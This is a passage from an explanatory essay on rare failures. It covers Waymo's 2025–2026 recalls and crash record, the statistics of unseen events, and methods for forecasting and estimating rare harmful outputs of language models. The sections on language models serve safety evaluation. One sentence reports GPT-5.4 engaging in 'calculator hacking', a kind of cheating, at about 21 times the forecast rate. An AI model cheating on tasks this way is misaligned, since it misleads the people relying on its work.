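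In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a stopped school bus. Police had issued 12 citations by mid-November, but nobody was hit. The cars detected the buses correctly but chose the wrong action, because one reasonable rule (don't block a bus) overrode another (don't pass a stopped school bus). The cars had handled this situation before, and an update to one part of the software caused the failure.

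Waymo installed a correction on all the cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

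The later incidents may also have other causes. In its earlier investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo about every kind of improper passing, including passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm, but Waymo's correction mainly dealt with cars that stopped and then moved off too soon.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a spike in their requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough for an answer to add to the congestion.

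The cars recognised the dark signals and had a suitable rule for crossing them. The fallback, which was to ask remote staff for confirmation, failed only when many cars needed it at once. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't judge how overloaded the remote staff were.

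Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". This should reduce the load on remote staff, although it presumably also means that a person no longer checks some crossings.

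### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane, Quartz (2026) reported. The road had a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impossible to cross, slowed down, and kept going.

In this case the software detected the water, but slowing down was not a strong enough response. A car can lose control in deep water even at low speed, although slowing down is sensible for many uncertain hazards. The fault affected only faster roads, where stopping is more dangerous because another vehicle may hit the stationary car. That may be why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it, but Waymo gave no reason in the report.

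The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before a flood exposed it. On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. On 11 May NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report. The restriction makes a car less likely to encounter a flood, but it doesn't help a car that encounters one that wasn't forecast.

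### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway roadworks caused more persistent trouble. On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

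In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a failure of perception, and the second is a failure of decision much like the one with the school buses. All the cars ran closely related software, which helps explain how seven of them could make the same mistake in one day.

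Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It started installing new software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, prioritised them over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

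### California's restriction and the November recalls

The problem came back, with eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones.

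The three cars were on US Route 101 near Burlingame (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). In another incident that week, a car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes behind a patrol car. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department called the company's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the restriction would stay until Waymo showed it had taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

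On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries but did not yet have a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

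A human driver would normally remember an officer's instruction to stop even if a lorry passed in front of the officer. The car apparently did not retain the instruction, which loosely resembles the Tempe crash, where the software did not use its earlier observations. Waymo finished updating the cars for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Press reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, gives the same number for the freeway recall. Both recalls apply to the same fleet, so adding the two figures would count the same vehicles twice. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number from June's construction-zone recall.

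| Recall filed | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Driving into floodwater | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending in May |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
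| November 2026 | Traffic directed by hand | 4,488 | New software, November 2026 |

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on the freeway remedy, and its cars were still off the freeways.

### Repairing one case at a time

Waymo's developers had thought of school buses, dark traffic signals, floodwater, roadworks and police officers, and had written software for most of them, so none of these events was an unknown unknown. The cars failed on details, such as a changed prediction about a bus, a particular arrangement of cones, or an officer who briefly disappeared from view. Such details can combine in an enormous number of ways, a difficulty Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity.

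The cases in October and November show that the June remedy did not solve the problem, but not how much it helped. Waymo's reports list 13 entries into construction zones in April and May, and 11 entries into closed lanes between October and early November. But the fleet had grown, so comparing the rates would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

Fixing the causes of past incidents prevents fewer future ones when the causes are more varied. Suppose ten equally common layouts of cones mislead the cars. If engineers wait for 13 independent incidents and then completely fix every layout involved, the rate of incidents will fall by about three quarters. With 200 such layouts, it will fall by only about 6%. The real incidents in April and May were probably less informative than 13 independent ones, because they all fell on three days and several cars may have met the same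 closure.

Engineers can do better than this if a repair also works on layouts they haven't seen. The June software was an attempt at that, since it slowed the car whenever the car might be in a construction zone, without having to recognise a particular site. It still missed some closures, and the car won't slow down for a construction zone if the software doesn't flag the possibility of one.

Restricting where the cars drive keeps them out of a whole class of situations, whatever causes the failures. Waymo has now done this for floods and, three times in 2026, for freeways. Restrictions also limit the service, and it is difficult to decide when to lift them. In June Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the new software. California now requires that the evidence for lifting a restriction satisfy the regulator as well as the company.

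### The crash record

Waymo also publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody. The published reductions imply roughly these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 | −95% |
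| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The figures for Waymo come from crash reports that federal rules require, and include crashes that were another driver's fault. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo's analysts then adjust the human figures for where in each city Waymo's cars drive. For example, if human drivers have 0.1 serious crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 0.4 in the centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, their average for the city is 0.16. If Waymo does 75% of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is a human rate of 0.325, about twice as high.

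Waymo's analysis of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but the company has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and released the data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent cars, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

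The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage would be smaller in a comparison with sober, attentive ones. Waymo also does not adjust the comparison for the time of day. Its cars travel without passengers part of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags still work in an empty car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

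Human drivers fail to report many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the row for any reported injury by assuming that police never hear of 32% of such crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so the human total there may be too low.

A count of only three is also subject to chance. If the human figure of 58 is right, three crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers, the human figure would have to be nearly 20 times too high. None of the known problems comes close to causing an error that large, so there is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes on ordinary streets.

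Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison. A low crash rate also does not rule out serious mistakes in individual cases. Federal investigators are examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### How both findings can be true

The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. It therefore excludes the closed-lane cases, and a crash in one of those lanes would not have changed the 95% figure.

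The total for city streets also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. It therefore omits cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone or delays an ambulance during a power cut. Such events matter because they could have caused harm, or because they did cause harm that no crash report records.

Including the freeway cases would barely change the average. Waymo's reports list 24 entries into construction zones or closed lanes in 2026. If each had a 1 in 50 chance of killing or seriously injuring someone, they would add about half a serious crash to Waymo's three, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even if the chance were 1 in 10, Waymo would have about 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

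Most of Waymo's advantage comes from common kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. That difference makes up nearly half of the total reduction in injury crashes. A driver that never gets drunk, tired or distracted can prevent many ordinary collisions and still be worse than most people at interpreting an unusual row of cones.

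The average also doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. Safer intersections do little for road workers in a closed lane when a car is driving towards them, and the car could hurt several of them at once. California's restriction fits both sets of evidence because it lets the cars keep driving on the streets where their record is good but keeps them away from those workers. The restriction has a drawback if passengers switch to human drivers for freeway trips, but nobody can say how large it is without a freeway crash comparison.

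Past crashes are a weaker guide to the safety of future software. Waymo combines crash data from every software version since the service began, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault into a fleet that already had a good record, and the fault did not show up in the crash totals because it caused no crashes.

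## How can the probability of an event that has never been seen be estimated?

Waymo's school-bus fault caused no crashes, but it could have caused one. An event that has never happened has a recorded frequency of zero, but zero is rarely a sensible estimate of its probability. Statisticians can put an upper limit on the probability or extrapolate from smaller events of the same kind. Both methods rely on assumptions that statisticians cannot fully check against the record.

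### No events in *n* trials

Suppose a machine has run *n* times without a fault, and each run independently has the same probability *p* of a fault. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a new braking system works in all of 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its probability of failure is 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true probability were higher, fewer than 5% of such test series would be free of failures.

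This limit is not a best estimate, because a much safer system would also be likely to pass all 3,000 tests. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule in the 18th century that gives a single estimate. After *s* events in *n* trials, the probability of an event on the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event that has occurred *s* times in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 3,002 after no failures in 3,000 tests. The rule assumes that every value of the probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial, which is a strong assumption. If a town lists 100 possible disasters and has had none of them in ten years, the rule gives each one a probability of 1/12 for the coming year, so the town should expect about eight of them. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives (*s* + ½)/(*n*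 + 1), which is about half of Laplace's figure when *s* is zero. The choice of prior largely determines the estimate when no events have been seen, though it matters little after many.

Both rules also require the trials to be independent and to resemble future use. For example, tests on dry roads set no upper limit on the probability of failure on ice. If the 3,000 tests consisted of 30 situations, each repeated 100 times with identical results, the developer has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 1 in 10.

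In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The rule of three gives the same answer, because 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

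A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. At the human rate, that would take almost 9 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. Waymo's fleet had driven nearly 275 million miles by June 2026, but it did so as a working taxi service. It also used many versions of its software, whereas the calculation assumes a constant death rate.

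### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to an event that somebody has already named. A record of many kinds of event also contains information about kinds that are missing from it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to use this information during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. If a record has *N* observations, and *N*₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen kinds is

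*N*₁ / *N*

Suppose a warehouse has logged 200 robot faults: 90 jammed wheels, 60 dirty sensors, 30 flat batteries, 12 loose cables, two kinds of fault that occurred twice each, and four that occurred once each. The estimated probability that the next fault will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of faults, which is 4/200, or 2%.

We can see why by removing one fault from the log and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 199. It will be missing only if the removed fault was one of the four that occurred once. So in 4 of the 200 possible cases, the removed fault would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. Kalai and colleagues used the same idea when they linked a language model's errors about birthdays to the share of birthdays that appear only once in its training text.

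The estimate is rough because so few kinds of fault occurred only once, and a typical error here would be about 1.4 percentage points. It also depends on how finely the staff classify faults. If they filed all four single faults under "other", the estimate would fall to zero. The estimate covers only the total probability of new kinds of fault, so the managers cannot use it to predict whether the next new fault will be a squeaking hinge or a fire.

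### Extrapolating from the largest events on record

When events vary in size, smaller ones can provide evidence about larger ones. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this. One common method looks only at values above a high threshold and studies their excesses, the amounts by which they pass it. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

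P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ), which has a much thinner tail. A negative ξ means that no event can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|.

Engineers who want to know how high a river might rise could proceed as follows:

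1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 metres. A lower one would bring in ordinary high water, which may follow a different pattern, and a higher one would leave too few floods to analyse.
2. Count the floods above the threshold and fit σ and ξ to their excesses. Say there were 100 floods in 50 years, or two a year, and σ is 0.5 metres.
3. Multiply the yearly number of floods by the probability of a given excess to get the expected frequency of a flood that high, even if no flood on record came close.

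The results depend heavily on the shape. This table keeps σ at 0.5 metres and changes only ξ:

| Shape ξ | Height passed once in 50 years | Height passed once in 1,000 years | Floods above an 8-metre wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5.5 m | 6.0 m | Never |
| 0 | 6.3 m | 7.8 m | Once in about 1,500 years |
| 0.2 | 7.8 m | 12.9 m | Once in about 60 years |

An estimate of ξ from 100 floods has a standard error of about 0.1. If the best estimate is 0, the data are roughly compatible with both −0.2 and 0.2, so the engineers can't be sure whether the wall will fail within a lifetime or never. Reporting only the middle row would hide most of this uncertainty. The engineers can narrow the range by adding data from similar rivers or from traces of floods that happened before the record began.

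The method also assumes that the process that produced the record will continue. If a city paves the land upstream, more rain will run straight into the river, and future floods will be larger than the record suggests. The record may also lack floods from a rarer cause. If melting snow produced all 100 floods, the fitted curve contains no information about a tropical storm that reaches the valley once in 300 years. FourCastNet had a similar weakness, since it did not learn about strong tropical cyclones from training on strong storms at higher latitudes.

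### Errors in the analysis itself

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion has really calculated its probability on the condition that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that for very small probabilities this condition can matter more than the calculation. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

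P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of an event at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possible flaw adds one in ten million to the risk (1/1,000 × 1/10,000). The total is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. An independent check that made a flaw less likely would lower the total, whereas a more detailed calculation that cut the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change it.

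An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. In hospitals, where errors can be fatal, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Flaws can also lie in the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

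Their main case concerns particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis of an American collider, RHIC, put the yearly risk of one such disaster below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years.

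One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true in general, but that an estimate of one in a billion can fall only very slightly, while it could rise a great deal. A second objection is that the same reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one.

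The formula's weakest point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest quantity to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected analysis put the collider risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, as in Ord and colleagues' example, the total risk is one in a million. If the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the total is only two in a billion, about twice the reported figure. Although the formula therefore does not prove that a particular risk is high, it gives a good reason to distrust extremely small numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned one such number in a talk, a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster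 at the Large Hadron Collider.

Several independent arguments protect against error better than one long argument. In their safety analysis of the collider, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, and that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so would also have shown up in nature. If both claims were wrong, they argued, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars long ago. All three arguments would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. However, they could rely on the same mistaken physics, so multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would give too low a figure.

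### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer might test a language model on a thousand requests before release and then receive billions. If all thousand replies are acceptable, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the rate of bad replies, which would still allow up to 3 million per billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast failures across far more requests than were tested.

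A model chooses its words partly at random, so each request has its own probability of producing a bad reply, even if none appears in the test. When the bad reply was a specified text, the researchers could calculate this probability directly from the model's word probabilities. They converted each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), took the ten highest scores in the test, and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest request in a much larger set.

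For example, suppose that 1 request in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a bad reply, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in rarity, it will be about 1.8 for the riskiest 1 request in 100,000, or a probability of about 1.7%. A developer who had seen no bad replies would then know to expect some.

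In experiments with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 requests based on a test of 900 were within a factor of 10 of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, and 72% of its forecasts were too low. The experiments never extrapolated to more than about 1,000 times the size of the test, and the test requests always came from the same source as the later ones.

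Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same method to real users' prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models tested. According to their analysis, forecasts can be too low because the scores have a heavier tail than the straight line allows for, or because the test lacks a rare kind of request that appears in use. Both problems also affect flood forecasts. Random error, by contrast, usually makes the forecast too high.

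Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its highest scores fall on a line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, and the worst-case risk also fell. The approach is unusual because it changes the system to suit the forecast, and it works only if the developers' training tasks include the rare kinds of task that matter.

Most harmful replies have no fixed wording, so researchers have to estimate their probability from samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition needs. The method, a form of importance sampling, samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often and corrects for the alteration. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply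 to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but to 74% at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem in which they could check the answers. They tested methods for estimating how often three very small models, given random text, would output a particular next word or word fragment. They chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

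Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that trigger the output, worked best. The main alternative did not need to find such an input. It split the network's internal values for each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real cases into about 4 billion artificial ones. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent. Both methods beat plain sampling, but the output tested was a single word fragment, which is far simpler than the behaviour developers worry about, such as a harmful plan that an agent carries out over many steps.

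*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), one of two later papers that develop the alternatives to searching, describes a method that reaches a rare output through a series of easier stages, much as a 1 in a billion event can consist of nine successive events, each with a probability of 1 in 10. On the same small models, this method had less overall bias than the recombination method, which tended to overestimate. Which method was better depended on how harmful each kind of error was. The recombination method can be preferable if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

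Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the probability of rare events without sampling, by calculating the approximate distribution of a network's internal values layer by layer. The typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of roughly 1 in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, which would almost always miss such events. So far the method works well only for networks with random weights, because training gives the weights a structure that the calculation does not take into account.

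*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct approach that OpenAI tried on its own products. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating the researchers call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

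Overall, the simulation did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful where a rate changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. The simulation also still relies on counting, so a behaviour that never appears in 100,000 simulated conversations could have a rate of 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 cases in a billion conversations.

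### How people judge small probabilities

When data and models can't provide an estimate, people have to rely on judgement, and their judgements of rare events depend on how they learned about them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in 2004 by asking people to choose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read a description of the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and seeing what happened.

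The usual explanation is that people who read about a rare event give it too much weight, and people who rely on experience give it too little. Much of this underweighting comes from small samples. Participants typically tried each button about seven times, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing an event that has a 10% chance of occurring on each try. Part of the difference between the two groups remained in some later experiments that gave people representative samples, so luck in sampling is not the only cause. Outside the laboratory, a worker who has skipped a safety check 200 times without harm has similarly misleading experience, while the person who wrote the safety manual has only a description of the risk.

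Forecasting tournaments offer evidence about more careful judgement. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which thousands of people gave probabilities for political and economic events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers' team won and identified a small group of "superforecasters" whose probabilities were unusually accurate and well calibrated year after year. But most of the questions were about events within the next year or so, and many had probabilities well above 1%.

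This record is weak evidence about skill with very small probabilities, because tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which barely penalises errors near zero. If events really have a 1% chance, a forecaster who gives them 0.1% scores worse than one who gives 1% by less than 0.0001 points per question on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 such questions to have a 95% chance that at least one of the events occurs.

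In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the probability of various threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave about a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert about 6%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but some shorter-term questions have been settled. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One miss proves little, because events with a 2% probability should sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

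The wording of a question can affect an estimate more than the choice of forecaster. When the institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was about 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed some very unlikely events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million. People without practice at such questions apparently have no stable number in mind, so their answers are a poor basis for multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

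## Can rare events be produced on purpose for training and testing?

Developers don't have to wait for a rare failure if they can cause it in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. But plain simulation, which repeats ordinary conditions and counts the failures, is still too slow. An estimate accurate to about 10% needs about 100 failures, because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs. At a minute per run, one computer would need 190 years. Failures that are ten times rarer require ten times as many runs, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes.

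### Making the failure common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by changing the simulated conditions so that failures become common, and then correcting for the change. Suppose that ordinary conditions produce a particular run *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure is

P = Σ *p*(*x*) *F*(*x*)

If *q*(*x*) is the probability of the same run in the altered simulator, multiplying and dividing by it leaves the total unchanged:

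P = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*)

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure by averaging over runs of the altered simulator, with each failure counting as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of run *x* in the original simulator and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered one. A failure that the altered simulator produces 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as one thousandth.

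Suppose a truck crashes whenever the vehicle ahead brakes hard on ice. Hard braking occurs in 1 run in 1,000 and ice, independently, in 1 in 1,000, so the truck crashes in 1 run in a million. If engineers raise hard braking to 1 run in 2 and ice to 1 in 5, the truck crashes in 1 run in 10, and each crash has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.2), or 1/100,000. About 90 of 900 runs will then end in a crash, which gives an estimated crash rate of (90 × 1/100,000)/900, or 1 in a million. The typical error is 10%, the same as from 100 million ordinary runs.

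This is an ideal case because every crash has the same weight. If the weights vary, a few crashes with large weights can dominate the estimate, and the engineers will need more runs.

### Missing a way of failing

The correction works only if the altered simulator can produce every kind of failure. Suppose the truck has a second fault the engineers don't know about. It hits pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van, but only on dry roads when nobody ahead is braking hard. This also happens in 1 run in a million, so the true crash rate is 2 in a million.

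Because the altered simulator has fewer dry roads and more hard braking, it produces the second crash in only 0.4 runs per million, with a weight of 2.5. A test of 900 runs has a more than 99.9% chance of missing this crash and giving an estimate of about 1 in a million, half the true rate. If the crash did occur, the estimate would jump to about 2,800 in a million. The estimates would average out to the true rate only if the test were repeated a very large number of times.

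In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) tested a standard method on a problem with three separate regions of failure, one of them easy to overlook. The method moves its samples in stages towards the failures it has already found. When failures were rarest, its average estimate was wrong by 24% with three clusters of samples and 31% with six. The 50 repeated estimates with three clusters typically varied by only about 7%, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Gao and Karniadakis then drew some early samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, which puts more of them far from the known failures, and removed unnecessary clusters. This reduced the error to about 8%.

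The weights are harder to control in language models because a reply is a long chain of random choices, and its weight is the product of the ratios for every word. A 10% increase in the ratio at each of 100 words multiplies the weight by about 14,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a copy of a model to produce a chosen rare output more often, and penalises the copy for departing too far from the original at any step. The method was tested on two small models with over 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. When the event was a particular word or word fragment appearing, and its probability was below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

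Yang and colleagues' method needs only a score that guides the copy towards the bad behaviour, while the earlier method by Angell and colleagues needs examples of that behaviour to start from. The estimates from Yang and colleagues' method are still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples, about 95% of repeated estimates for the rarest events on the smaller model were within a factor of 16 of the true value.

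### Searching for likely failures

Engineers often want to know how a system fails, so that they can repair it, as well as how often. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure using reinforcement learning. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. A search program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator advances one step, and the system under test responds.
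3. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search program receives a higher reward for causing a failure with likelier disturbances, and uses the rewards to improve its choices.

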